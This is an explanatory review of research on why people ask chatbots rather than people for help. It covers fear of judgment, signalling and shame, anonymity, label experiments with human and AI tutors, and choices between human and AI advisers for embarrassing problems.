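# Why people ask chatbots for help instead of people: fear of judgment, anonymity and ease of access

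## What asking a person for help costs, and what a chatbot changes

Help-seeking is the process of noticing that one needs help, choosing a source and asking it. Psychologists have studied it for about half a century, largely among pupils and students, and for nearly all of that time the source was usually a person, such as a teacher, classmate, doctor or friend. Chatbots such as ChatGPT now answer many of the same questions. One explanation for why people ask a chatbot instead is that they expect to lose little standing with others, and to owe them little, by doing so. The other is that chatbots are fast, cheap and always available. Both can be true at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

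For example, a first-year programming student might be stuck on a loop that won't stop, late in the evening, two days before a deadline. The lecturer explained loops five weeks ago. The student can paste the code into a chatbot, email the lecturer, or message a classmate who has already finished. The chatbot will reply in seconds. The lecturer will probably reply tomorrow, and will also mark the assignment. The classmate may reply in ten minutes, and will then know that the student does not understand loops.

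### Where the cost comes in

Researchers often divide help-seeking into eight steps: noticing a problem, concluding that it calls for help, deciding to ask, deciding what kind of help to ask for, choosing a source, asking, getting the help and using it. The first two can stay private. Concern about being judged enters at the third step, when the student weighs what the lecturer might think of them against getting the loop to work. It enters again when they choose a source and word the question. People do not always take the steps in order. Someone may have a source in mind before deciding to ask, so a new source can change whether they ask as well as whom they ask.

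The kind of help matters too. *Student help-seeking attitudes and behaviors in a digital era* (Qayyum, 2018) separates instrumental from executive help-seeking, a distinction that goes back to the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall. Instrumental help-seeking is asking for hints or explanations to solve the problem oneself ("why does this loop never end?"). Executive help-seeking is asking for the finished answer to avoid the work ("fix this"). *Academic Help-Seeking and Achievement of Postsecondary Students* (Fong and colleagues, 2023) pooled 108 studies with 37,941 students and found that those who sought help when they needed it did slightly better. Executive help-seeking went with lower achievement, according to Texas State University's summary of the work. These are correlations, and weak students may have more reason to want the answer.

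Research on this subject repeatedly measures two kinds of unease. Fear of negative evaluation is anxiety about being criticised or thought less of by others, in any setting. Help-seeking anxiety is the narrower unease about asking for help, which education researchers often call perceived threat. UC Santa Cruz's *Help-Seeking* page reproduces a modified version of a questionnaire that the psychologist Stuart Karabenick published in 2003. Students rate statements from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("completely true"). Two of the items on threat are "I would feel like a failure if I needed help" and "I would not want anyone to find out that I needed help". Separate items cover avoidance, such as guessing rather than asking when one does not understand. A student could feel like a failure for needing help even if nobody else knew, so being able to ask privately should reduce only the worry about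 being found out.

Unease of this kind seems to keep people from getting help they could use. *Attachment and Goal Orientation as Predictors of University Students' Academic Help-Seeking Intentions* (Flynn-Dastoor, 2006) describes a survey at a large American university in which 94% of students had needed help with courses or study skills during the previous term. Of those, 24% had asked nobody, not even a friend. In 1988, Karabenick and Knapp compared students' need for help with whether they sought it. Students in the greatest academic difficulty were less likely to seek help than those who struggled moderately, according to *Can We Chat Privately?* (Moore, Sanders and Looby), and as unlikely to seek it as those who needed it least, according to Flynn-Dastoor. Asking therefore rose with need up to a point and then fell. Karabenick and Knapp suspected that embarrassment and low self-worth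 were the cause, but the pattern alone cannot establish that, because a student who is far behind may also have given up on the course or may not know what to ask.

*Determinants of Help Seeking* (Butler, 1998) provides better evidence on motive. Butler sorted 272 pupils by their reasons for avoiding help in class, then let them request help with mathematics problems. Those who avoided help because they worried about looking unable requested the least. They were also the most likely to cheat, and the pattern was stronger among boys. So these pupils did want help, as long as nobody saw them getting it. A chatbot lets pupils get help almost unseen, often without breaking any rule.

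### Signalling and shame

*Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning* (Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang, 2019) distinguishes two reasons a person might avoid asking a question. Signalling is the worry that the question will change what the helper believes about the asker. For example, a lecturer with no particular opinion of a student may form a low one after the student emails a question. Shame is the discomfort of dealing with someone whose opinion of the asker is already low. A student whose lecturer has just marked their failed test has nothing left to reveal by asking, but may still stay away from the lecturer's office out of shame.

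Their model has a Seeker, who may or may not ask, and an Adviser. The Seeker asks when the following sum is greater than zero:

gain from asking = V + [φ(p₁) − φ(p₀)] + ψ(p₁)

V is the practical value of the answer, less the time and trouble of getting it. The probability p₁ is the Adviser's estimate, after the Seeker asks, that the Seeker has high ability, and p₀ is the same estimate if the Seeker stays silent. The function φ turns the Adviser's opinion into reputation, so the bracket is the signalling term. It is negative when asking lowers the opinion and zero when the opinion does not change. The function ψ represents how the conversation itself feels, which depends on how low the opinion is, whether or not asking lowered it. Of the two explanations for chatbot use, speed and low price raise V, while the absence of a person who forms opinions affects the other terms.

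To measure those terms, Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,247 pairs of villagers in 70 villages in Karnataka, India. On the third day, each Seeker would guess which of two boxes held a prize worth 180 rupees on average, more than a day's wage. Each clue pointed to the right box with probability 0.55. The Seeker could keep a few clues of their own or visit a named Adviser in the village to collect a voucher for a different number of clues, usually a larger one. In some villages, the researchers set the Seeker's own number of clues at random. In others, the number rose with the Seeker's score on a short reasoning test, so asking the Adviser for help suggested a low score. Separately, in some villages, the researchers told the Adviser the Seeker's score whether or not the Seeker asked for help.

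The main comparison covers low scorers who held few clues. When clues were random and scores stayed private, 20.9% of them visited the Adviser. When clues depended on the score, the rate was 11.5 percentage points lower, a 55% drop (p = 0.04). The prize, the walk and the number of clues on offer were the same in both cases, but a visit would reveal a low score only when clues depended on the score.

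The evidence for shame is weaker. In villages where clues were given at random, a visit revealed nothing about ability, so signalling could not deter anyone. Telling the Adviser the score there still cut visits by 13.6 percentage points, or 65%, but with p = 0.08 the drop could be due to chance. Where clues depended on the score and the Adviser knew the score, low scorers visited almost as often as in the baseline, although shame should have deterred them. Chandrasekhar and colleagues point out that in those villages the Adviser could see that the Seeker needed the clues. Perhaps having an obvious reason to ask makes asking less embarrassing. They estimate that signalling matters about eight times as much as shame for the same fall in the Adviser's opinion, but this ratio depends on the functional forms they assumed.

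The results depended on who the Adviser was. Between people who were not friends, tying clues to the score cut visits by 13.9 percentage points from 18.2% (p = 0.018). Between friends, the same change cut them by only 2.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Shame showed the opposite pattern. Among members of the same caste, revealing the score cut visits by 16.3 points from 20.1% (p = 0.057). Friends already know roughly how able one is, so there is little left to signal and more to be ashamed of. If this carries over to a university, a stuck student avoids emailing the lecturer mainly for fear of what the email will reveal. If the student avoids asking a close friend at all, it is out of shame at what the friend already knows.

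Fear of judgment keeps people from asking for help, and it often leads them to ask someone who knows less. Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed 122 people in four other villages of the region. In 88% of the interviews, villagers felt a limit on how often they could approach someone for advice, and 64% of those said this was because they didn't want to look weak or uninformed. About 60% said they already knew everything relevant that the people they felt comfortable approaching could tell them, while 70% said the person they would consult if nothing held them back did know more. Qayyum found a milder version of this among college students, who overwhelmingly preferred classmates to instructors. Their sense of threat helped to predict whether they went to an instructor outside class.

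### How much a question gives away

People may also overestimate how much a question reveals about them. In the villages where clues depended on the score, 12.9% of low scorers and 7.9% of high scorers went to the Adviser. An Adviser who reasoned correctly from those rates would lower the probability that a visitor was a high scorer only from 53% to 41%. Where clues were random, the Adviser could learn almost nothing about a visitor's score from the visit. On these numbers, a student who expects one question about loops to settle the lecturer's opinion of them is too pessimistic.

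This calculation shows what a sensible Adviser would infer, not what the villagers feared or what the Advisers in fact thought, so it cannot prove that the fear was excessive. In the model, a fear can also be accurate and still avoidable. If hardly anyone in a class asks questions, only the most desperate do, so a raised hand is strong evidence of trouble, but it means little if everyone asks. The same group can settle into either habit, and a temporary push can move it from silence to asking. Shame is harder to shift, because a person can feel it even when nobody learns anything new.

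Another remedy is a private channel, such as the telephone hotline for farmers that Chandrasekhar and colleagues mention. Neighbours cannot see who calls, so signalling matters less. They add that callers might still feel some shame, even with a remote adviser. By that reasoning, a chatbot should remove most of the worry about what asking signals to others, but less of the feeling of failure that a person can have in private.

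### Four features that come in one package

In 2004 the psychologist John Suler gave the name "online disinhibition effect" to people's tendency to say things online that they would hold back face to face. The benign kind includes confiding secrets and embarrassing details, and the toxic kind includes insults and threats. Suler was describing people who write to other people. The usual causes (anonymity, a delay before the reply, not seeing the other person's face) tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them makes people less inhibited.

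Chatbots raise the same difficulty with different features. No person hears the question, the asker may be anonymous, and the question may stay private. Help is also quick, cheap and easy to get, whatever the asker feels about being judged.

An experimenter can test whether the absence of a human listener matters by keeping the answers, speed and record-keeping identical and changing only whether people believe a human is replying. If people ask more freely when they think a machine is replying, ease of access cannot be the reason. Karabenick and Knapp (1988) came close to this design by having students choose between help from a person and help from a computer. The evidence on self-disclosure is broad. In *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, Weisband and Kiesler (1996) combined 39 studies from 1969 to 1994 that compared computer forms with interviews and paper forms, and found that people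 revealed more about themselves on the computer. The comparison with interviews is consistent with the idea that a listener inhibits people, but paper forms have no listener either, so any advantage over paper must have another cause.

Anonymity means that whoever receives or later reads the question cannot identify the asker. If students ask a human tutor who does not know their names as freely as they ask a chatbot, then anonymity is enough and the machine adds nothing. Another test is to put the chatbot behind a university login and see whether use falls. Kitsantas and Chow (2007), in *College students' perceived threat and preference for seeking help*, surveyed 472 students and found that those whose courses had an online part felt less threatened by asking for help than those in traditional classes. Their instructors presumably knew who they were, which suggests that some distance helps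 even without anonymity. But the students were not randomly assigned to their courses, and those who choose distance courses may differ from the start.

A question is private when it reaches only people the asker chose, even if they can identify the asker. An email to the lecturer is private, although the lecturer knows who sent it. An unsigned post on the class forum is anonymous, but the whole class can read it. In *Help Seeking*, Shapiro (1978) falsely told participants that they were doing badly at judging how neurotic other people were, and let them consult a set of guidelines. The experiment varied separately whether their performance was public and whether consulting the guidelines was public. People were most likely to seek help when their performance was public and their help-seeking was private. They had good reason to do well and could hide that they had used help. The help always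 came from the same guidelines, so the presence of a human listener cannot explain the difference. A similar experiment with chatbots could tell half the students in a course that the lecturer receives their transcripts, then record which questions those students stop asking. It would vary what students believe about privacy, since providers may store the chats in any case.

*A comparison of technologically mediated and face-to-face help-seeking* found that lower-performing students were more willing than higher-performing ones to use online office hours and the discussion board. Classmates can normally read a discussion board, so privacy is not always what draws struggling students to online help. Perhaps these students wanted to avoid the classroom or speaking aloud.

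If accessibility alone explained the move to chatbots, people would shift dull and embarrassing questions to them at the same rate, and those who dread criticism would be no keener on chatbots than anyone else. Students would also return to a lecturer who answered within seconds at midnight. Comparing two chatbots is useful because neither is a person who could think less of the student. In *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (Gray and Hobbs, 2026), fifteen computing students worked through six tasks with Beacon, a chatbot that draws its answers from their course materials and tries to withhold finished solutions. Many of the students found it slow compared with commercial chatbots. One predicted that students looking for the quick route would use a mainstream chatbot that hands over the answer. Fear of judgment cannot explain that preference, but speed and a desire for executive help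 can.

In the same study, thirteen of the fifteen agreed that Beacon made it easier to seek help privately, and eight agreed that it made them less anxious when they were unsure of a topic. One student praised Beacon both for its immediate support and for making it easier to ask questions that would be embarrassing in class. The comment probably reflects how the choice feels to a student stuck on a problem late at night, but researchers can't tell from it how much of the appeal was speed and how much was relief from embarrassment.

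## Experiments that change only whom people think they are asking

A label experiment keeps the helper the same and changes only whether participants believe it is a human or a machine. Suppose the student with the endless loop and other students type questions into a chat window, and a tutor in another room answers them. The researchers tell half the students that a person is typing and the other half that a program is. Speed, price and quality are the same for everyone, so any difference in what the two groups ask must come from their beliefs about who is answering.

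Labeling the listener a chatbot or a person can change more than whether people expect to be judged. A student might also think that a program knows more about Python than a teaching assistant does, that it will misunderstand a vague question, or that it cannot care whether anyone passes the course. In the model that Chandrasekhar and colleagues built for their village experiment, a label would not change the real value of the help but could change the value the student expects. So if people respond differently to the two labels, fear of judgment is not necessarily the reason. To test whether it is, researchers can measure fear of negative evaluation directly, or check whether the label matters more when people have more to lose, such as when they ask about drug use rather than breakfast.

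The design also relies on deception, so participants have to believe the label. Whoever plays the helper should not know which label a participant has heard, because knowing could make the helper warmer or stiffer. Researchers have had trouble both with convincing participants and with keeping helpers unaware of the label.

### A choice between a computer and a person

*Effects of computer privacy on help-seeking* (Karabenick and Knapp, 1988), an experiment on the choice between a person and a computer, falls short of this design. Moore and colleagues report that Karabenick and Knapp concluded that the privacy of a computer can increase help-seeking when students are likely to fail. They thought students preferred the computer because it spared them embarrassment in front of someone else. The link with likely failure fits that explanation, because failure makes asking a person more revealing.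 Failure also makes help more valuable, but this is true of help from either a person or a computer, so it cannot by itself explain a preference for the computer.

However, the experiment changed the source of help itself, along with everything else that distinguishes a computer from a person. Students who turn to a computer avoid an awkward moment, but they also avoid the effort of starting a conversation and waiting for the other person to finish what they are doing. A student who simply found the computer more convenient would have made the same choice. Karabenick and Knapp suggested follow-up experiments that would vary both the source of help and whether students did the task itself on a computer, which could show whether people ask the computer mainly because they are already using one. They also proposed surveys of what students and workers believed about monitoring on shared computer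 systems, which matters because people who think the operator is reading their requests would not expect much privacy from a computer.

Moore and colleagues took up that last suggestion with library live chat, in which a student types and a librarian replies. They surveyed 532 students at a large public university in the American South. Each extra point on a five-point scale of anxiety about looking for information was associated with 32% higher odds of a stronger stated intention to use live chat. More anxious students also worried more about their privacy in the chat, and that worry put them off. Once the researchers allowed for it, the figure for anxiety rose to 51%. These are correlations, and they concern what students said they would do. Still, they suggest that a screen appeals to anxious students even when a person is at the other end, so Karabenick and Knapp's result may be partly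 due to the screen as well as to the absence of a person.

### One interviewer, two descriptions

*It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, came much closer to the pure design, although its participants answered questions rather than asking them. The interviewer was SimSensei, an animated character that screens people for mental health problems through a spoken interview. It starts with easy questions, such as where the person is from, then asks about symptoms such as poor sleep, and ends with pleasant topics, such as what the person is most proud of. It nods, smiles and offers sympathy throughout.

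The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and randomly told each of them one of two stories. In one, artificial intelligence ran the character. In the other, the character was "like a puppet", and a colleague in another room who could see and hear the participant picked its lines from a set of recordings. The researchers promised everyone anonymity, and each participant sat alone with the screen. Whichever story participants heard, a hidden operator controlled the character in some interviews and software controlled it in the rest. Some people therefore confided in a human while believing they were talking to a program, and others did the reverse.

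Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire on fear of negative evaluation, reworded to ask about the interview. Those who believed that software controlled the character averaged 16.5 points, and those who believed that a human operator did averaged 18.6 (p = 0.03). The first group also scored lower on impression management, the tendency to present oneself in an implausibly good light, averaging 56.3 against 59.8 (p = 0.05). Both scores depended on what the experimenter had told participants, and who actually controlled the character made no detectable difference. Average fear was 17.2 with a hidden operator and 18.0 with the software, even though the software made more errors and participants rated it as less usable.

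Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires are weak evidence of what people reveal. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, a journal article by the same team, with Lucas as first author, reported that people disclosed information more honestly and openly, and displayed their sadness more intensely, when they thought only the computer was listening. People have less control over their expressions during an interview than over their answers to a questionnaire, so the more intense sadness makes it less likely that the label only changed how participants described themselves afterwards.

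The effect on fear is probably smaller than the conference paper suggests. It reports a difference of 0.75 standard deviations, which would be large, but the averages and standard errors in the same paper imply about 0.4. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the people they had recruited. They dropped 21 interviews in which the hidden operator had found out which story the participant had heard, along with everyone who answered incorrectly when asked who had controlled the character. These exclusions make sense for studying the effect of belief, but they mean that random assignment no longer fully ensures the groups are comparable, because people who disbelieve the story they were told may differ in other ways from people who accept it.

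The two groups differed in whether participants thought somebody was listening at that moment. One participant who had heard the puppet story complained about the people in the other room, saying, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Lucas described the finding to USC Today as a difference between what people will admit "in person versus anonymously". Strictly speaking, anonymity cannot account for it, because the researchers promised it to both groups, and neither group had anyone in the room.

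Gratch and colleagues point to an older survey method with a similar result. The interviewer reads a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. Respondents know somebody will eventually read the sheet, yet they answer more honestly than when they tell the interviewer directly. If that holds for chatbots, people may type freely even when they know the company keeps their chats, because nobody reacts while they type.

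### Faces, forms and familiarity

An animated face may cause some of the same inhibition as a human listener. Pickard and Roster (2020) compared a human interviewer, an animated one and a faceless computer interview that played recorded questions. People disclosed more in the faceless interview than to either interviewer with a face, and disclosure did not differ significantly between the human and the animated character. Pickard and Roster suggest that the mere presence of a human face can inhibit disclosure. The three interviews differed in more than their description, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of whom people think they are asking. But the result suggests that an ordinary text chatbot, which has no face, may put people at ease more than SimSensei did.

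Who sees the answers can matter more than whether the interviewer has a face. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, found that military service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on the official health form. The form has no face, but it goes to the service member's employer, so someone with a career to protect has good reason to leave symptoms out.

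The meta-analysis of computer forms by Weisband and Kiesler covers many more people and much simpler machines. On average, computer forms raised disclosure by 0.33 standard deviations, or by 0.21 excluding six studies with extreme results. The advantage was 0.62 over face-to-face interviews but only 0.20 over paper forms. Since paper forms have no listener either, the gap between the two figures gives a rough idea of how much an interviewer's presence reduces disclosure. The estimate is rough because most of the studies made only one of the two comparisons, with different people and different questions.

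The effect was also larger where people had more at stake. It was 0.35 for sensitive topics such as mental health, crime and drug use, and 0.16 for other topics. Medical and psychiatric patients showed a larger effect than students or other adults. If people disclosed more on computers only because typing is quick or computers were new to them, the topic should have made little difference. We would expect the difference if people feared judgment, although Weisband and Kiesler note that patients may also have known less about computers.

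The effect shrank over the years. It was 0.63 in studies from 1969 to 1982, 0.28 in those from 1983 to 1986 and 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991. In studies from 1992 to 1994, it was significantly lower than in the first and third periods, though it had not disappeared. Early studies asked more sensitive questions and used more patients, but the decline remained when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at studies that did so.

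One explanation for the decline is that people learned to distrust computers as they got used to them. If so, students, who presumably knew computers better, should have shown a smaller effect than other adults. Their effect was slightly larger, 0.29 against 0.16, though the difference could be chance. Weisband and Kiesler also cite research in which computer scientists disclosed even more on a computer than other people did. Perhaps experts stop thinking about a risk they are used to. The other explanation Weisband and Kiesler offer is that computer forms had come to look like paper questionnaires, which may have reminded people that somebody was assessing them. A chat window doesn't look like a test, so the decline may not carry over to chatbots. It is still a reason not to assume that people will confide in a machine in ten years' time as readily as they do when it is new.

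Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which, over time, people who dealt repeatedly with an animated character tried harder to look good, while those who used a text-based system tried less hard. Perhaps people come to treat a character with a face as an acquaintance whose opinion matters.

### One tutor, two names

Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, brought the label experiment to tutoring, where people ask for help. They recruited 27 students, all aged 18 or 19, from introductory programming courses. Each student had two text-chat sessions of about half an hour and practised explaining in plain English what short pieces of Python code did. The researchers said that one tutor was human and the other an AI, and varied which came first, but the same researcher played both. This kept reply speed the same under both labels, which an ordinary comparison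 between a chatbot and a human tutor cannot do. To explain the supposed AI's slow replies, the researchers said they had slowed it down to give students time to reflect.

The tutor worked from a shared script of greetings, hints and praise, but also had to improvise. At first the tutor used a separate account for each of the two roles and so knew which one to play. After the tenth student, the tutor worried that knowing the role might affect the tutoring, so the researchers switched to a single account called "Tutor", which kept the tutor from knowing what the student believed. The tutor's messages before and after the change showed no clear difference.

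After each session, students rated the tutor on four scales.

| Scale | Maximum | Median, human label | Median, AI label | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support (such as feeling understood and having choices) | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Competence (feeling capable) | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Relatedness (such as liking the tutor and feeling that the tutor cares) | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

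Three of the medians favour the human label, but none of the differences met the significance threshold of 0.0125. Vu and colleagues lowered it from the usual 0.05 because running four tests at that level gives nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. With 27 students, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Gratch and colleagues found. The ratings were also high under both labels, which left little room for a difference in enjoyment or competence.

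None of the four scales measures fear of being judged, but in interviews after the sessions, five students said they had felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor. One said of the AI, "I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge". Another had not wanted to "overwhelm the human tutor with a barrage of questions" and felt freer to send the AI several messages in a row. That student seems to have worried about being a burden rather than looking stupid. Both worries can make people reluctant to ask a person for help, but most of the experiments measure only the fear of looking bad.

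The same pressure could be useful. One of the students who felt it said knowing a human was there made them try harder, and four students found the human tutor more motivating. Eleven doubted an AI could offer real connection or care. One responded to the human tutor's greeting but only wanted to get on with the problem when the supposed AI greeted them.

Students also worded their messages differently, though 14 of the 27 noticed no difference in their own conduct. Nine were chattier with the human. Seven spelled things out more for the AI because they expected a human to guess what they meant. Three gave the human more detail, including one who organised their thoughts before writing to the human but left the AI to sort them out. Putting a question into words can help a student understand the problem, so a student who feels free to send a half-formed question may ask sooner but learn less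 from writing it.

Vu and colleagues did not check whether students believed the labels, a weakness that the interviewer study avoided. Several students thought that the human tutor sounded like an AI, partly because of the enthusiastic tone and correct punctuation. One student, who opened with a joke and got a scripted reply, found it less frustrating to imagine that the human tutor was an AI. If some students suspected that both tutors were machines, the experiment understates the label's effect. The researcher who played the tutor also analysed the interviews. Nine students warned that the sessions may have felt different because the problems were different.

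### Praise from a machine

Earlier experiments with written feedback help explain why the human label scored higher on warmth. Lipnevich and Smith (2009) gave students detailed comments on their essays and told them the comments came from either an instructor or a computer. According to Vu and colleagues, the label had little effect on how well students did. In a follow-up study, though, some students who believed a computer had written their comments discounted its praise because they assumed it had been programmed to praise everybody.

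Students may discount a machine's criticism for the same reason. If they don't value a program's good opinion, they have no reason to dread a bad one. The relief some students felt and the coldness others complained of would then both come from the belief that nobody is forming an opinion of them. Making a chatbot's praise feel more sincere might also make its criticism hurt more.

Other label studies show that people attach more than one idea to the word "AI". In experiments by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus, described by Vu and colleagues, students trusted a feedback provider more, especially its expertise, when they thought it was an AI. But Abendschein and colleagues found that students rated a grader higher on competence, trustworthiness and goodwill when they believed it was human. Rubin and colleagues (2025) and Yin and colleagues (2024) found that people see identical messages as less empathic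 and supportive when they think an AI wrote them. A student who prefers the AI label might therefore be avoiding judgment or looking for an expert, and we cannot tell which from an experiment that records only the preference.

### From confiding to asking

Most of this evidence concerns disclosure, which differs from help-seeking. In an interview, someone else raises the subject, and a person can finish it while giving guarded answers. A student who needs help has to raise the subject, and gets nothing by keeping quiet. Asking why a loop never ends also reveals that the student cannot do the work, which is a different admission from a secret such as drinking too much. A label that makes people more candid might therefore not make them ask for help more often. Vu and colleagues studied a situation in which students could ask, but their evidence on asking is what students recalled after two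 short sessions with a tutor they would not meet again. A student who has to face the same lecturer every week for a term probably has more to fear, but may also have come to trust that lecturer. Experiments in which people choose between a human and an AI adviser are closer to the decision to ask, but they usually don't keep the helper the same across conditions, as label experiments do.

One experiment did count requests for help. Park and colleagues always used a computer as the helper and varied only whether it had a few humanlike features. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that participants in a first study felt more embarrassed about getting help from the humanlike version, but only if they believed that intelligence is fixed. In a second study, 171 university students read invented science articles arguing either that intelligence is stable or that people can change it. They then worked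 on word problems and could take a hint from the computer if they chose.

Students who had read that intelligence is fixed took fewer hints and got more problems wrong when the helper had humanlike features, according to the website TherapyToronto's account of the research. The hints came from a computer in every case, so ease of access cannot explain the difference. The result points to fear of judgment, which should be stronger in people who think ability is fixed, because to them needing a hint seems to reveal a permanent limit.

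The helper in this experiment could not judge the students, and they had no reason to think it could. Yet a few humanlike features made some of them behave as if it could. Companies that give a chatbot a name, a face and a personality to make it more inviting may therefore discourage the students who are most afraid of looking stupid.

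## Embarrassing problems: the experiments on choosing a human or an AI adviser

People who need professional advice tend to prefer a human adviser, but an embarrassing problem can make them prefer an AI. Eric So of MIT and Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago tested this in three experiments, described in the 2026 paper *AI Advisers and the Competence-Judgment Tradeoff in Information Disclosure*. Vereckey reports in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* that participants thought humans were more competent than AI with financial, technological, medical and career problems. Even when the researchers described the two as about equally competent, most people preferred the human and would pay more for one.

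### One debt, two causes

In the first experiment, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some read that the debt came from unavoidable medical bills, and others that it came from frivolous spending. Participants then said whether they would rather explain the problem to a human or an AI, and rated how embarrassed they would be. Most people preferred the human, except when the cause was embarrassing.

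Convenience cannot explain that exception, because a chatbot is just as quick and cheap whatever caused the debt. But the two causes may call for different help. Someone with medical bills may want an adviser who can negotiate with the hospital, while someone who overspent mainly needs a budget, which people may trust a chatbot to draw up.

The second experiment, with 744 people, varied embarrassment and competence separately. In one of the more embarrassing scenarios, a person was caught overstating their professional qualifications. Independent experts rated and described how competent the human and AI advisers were. Embarrassment and a highly skilled AI each made people more likely to choose the AI, and either factor could decide the choice if it was strong enough. Because participants had a description of each adviser's skill, it is harder to argue that they chose the AI because they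 thought it was better at embarrassing problems.

In both experiments, participants predicted their own behaviour. Imagined shame is probably weaker than real shame, so the experiments may understate its effect. But someone who reads about frivolous spending and then picks between a human and an AI can probably guess what the researchers are looking for, which could exaggerate the effect.

In the third experiment, people told a human or an AI adviser about a real financial or technical problem that embarrassed them. The researchers paid them more for disclosing more. Two reviewers scored how directly each person admitted the cause of the problem, how much detail they gave and whether they tried to justify themselves. People tried to justify themselves to humans 33% of the time and to the AI 15%.

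An excuse such as "I only took out the store card because the boiler broke" may make a debtor look better, but it does nothing to reduce the debt. The gap therefore suggests that people cared more about the human's opinion. It is less clear that they confessed more to the AI, because Vereckey gives no figures for directness or detail. Excuses can also help an adviser. The broken boiler shows that the client has no savings for emergencies, and a client who feels no need to explain the store card might never mention the boiler.

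### The tradeoff as a rule

So, Sussman and Yang argue that people weigh an adviser's competence against the risk that the adviser will judge them. As a rule, a person chooses the AI when

J(human) − J(AI) > C(human) − C(AI)

C is the value the person expects to get from an adviser's competence, and J is how much they expect to mind that adviser's judgment, measured in the same units. The left side is the judgment they expect to avoid by choosing the AI, and the right side is the competence they expect to give up.

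The following numbers are invented. Suppose a person in debt thinks a human adviser's help would be worth $100 and an AI's help $70. They would give up $10 to avoid discussing medical bills with a human, and $50 to avoid discussing a shopping habit. They expect no judgment from the AI.

| Situation | Human: advice minus judgment | AI: advice minus judgment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bills | 100 − 10 = 90 | 70 − 0 = 70 | Human |
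| Shopping habit | 100 − 50 = 50 | 70 − 0 = 70 | AI |
| Medical bills, after the AI improves | 100 − 10 = 90 | 95 − 0 = 95 | AI |

Between the first two rows, only the embarrassment changes. Between the first and the last, only the AI's competence does.

The rule leaves out price and speed. If the AI also saves this person $25 in fees and waiting, they will take even the medical bills to the original, weaker AI, because 70 + 25 is more than 90. So a real client's choice of a chatbot does not by itself show that they were embarrassed.

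The rule also leaves out whatever made most people prefer a human of equal competence. Under the rule, even slight embarrassment should have sent them to the AI in that case. Perhaps they did not believe the description or wanted something else from a human. Humans can offer trust and continued support, according to So himself.

The client's third option is to ask nobody. If the shopping habit were so shameful that discussing it with a human cost the client $120, they would get no advice without a chatbot, and having one would leave them $70 better off. If the cost were $50, they would have gone to the human, so the chatbot would leave them only $20 better off, with worse advice. An AI option can therefore lead embarrassed people to seek help. To test that, an experiment needs to let people ask nobody, as well as choose between a human and an AI.

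### What the rule predicts as models improve

As people come to see AI advisers as more competent, less embarrassment is enough to make them choose an AI over a human. Chatbot use should then spread from shameful problems to slightly awkward ones, and eventually to problems that nobody minds discussing. At that point embarrassment would no longer predict who uses a chatbot, even if people disliked judgment as much as ever, because people who weren't embarrassed would use one too.

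According to So, AI advisers should do best where embarrassing situations are common and people think the models are at least as capable as humans. The paper concludes that adoption will also depend on "how domains differ in the social costs of disclosure", a line Zaino quotes in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*. By that reasoning, people should move to AI sooner for debt advice than for choosing a pension fund, if the models are equally good at both.

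Perceived competence is what matters here, and people may already rate AI higher for some kinds of advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another human or getting no advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. The humans were apparently not professionals, so this does not show that people rate a chatbot above a doctor or a financial adviser. Donations did not differ between the groups, so people can be more impressed by an adviser without being more influenced by it.

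Zaino also cites a 2026 survey by TD in which more than half of respondents used AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier. Embarrassment about debt can hardly have grown that much in a year, so most of the increase must have another cause, such as better models, easier access or habit. According to MIT Sloan (2026), more than half of adults in the United States and Britain have asked generative AI for financial advice, probably more than consult a human financial adviser. Many people cannot afford a human adviser, so they are not giving up an adviser's competence when they ask AI.

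### Choices with consequences

*Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying 'embarrassing' products online* (Roddel, 2025) describes research on shopping, led by Jianna Jin of the University of Notre Dame, that goes beyond imagined choices. PsyPost's *Why would shoppers prefer chatbots to humans* reports that participants preferred a store with a chatbot for diarrhoea medicine and a store with human staff for hay fever medicine. In another of Jin's studies, 595 people discussed skincare concerns with a real chatbot and were more willing to give their email address to it than to a human agent. An email address often identifies its owner, so anonymity is a poor explanation for their openness. A shop assistant also needs less expertise than a financial adviser, so by the rule a little embarrassment should be enough for shoppers to prefer a chatbot.

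In three studies reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 1,894 people recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month. They rated what it would be like to share it with a human stranger and with an AI, and chose one of them. On average, they expected the human to be 0.43 standard deviations more supportive than the AI, but also 0.71 standard deviations more judgmental. In each study, between 63% and 76% chose the AI.

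Here emotional support takes the place of competence, and the ratings predicted the choice much as the rule would suggest. Support was the strongest predictor, with the odds of choosing the human rising about threefold for each step in the human's favour (odds ratio 3.25). Seeming non-judgmental came next at 2.25, well ahead of good advice (1.40) and confidentiality (1.36). People who chose the human expected the two to be about equally judgmental, while those who chose the AI saw a very large difference. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in a study that reversed the order of the ratings and the choice, which makes it less likely that people who already preferred AI were adjusting their ratings to match.

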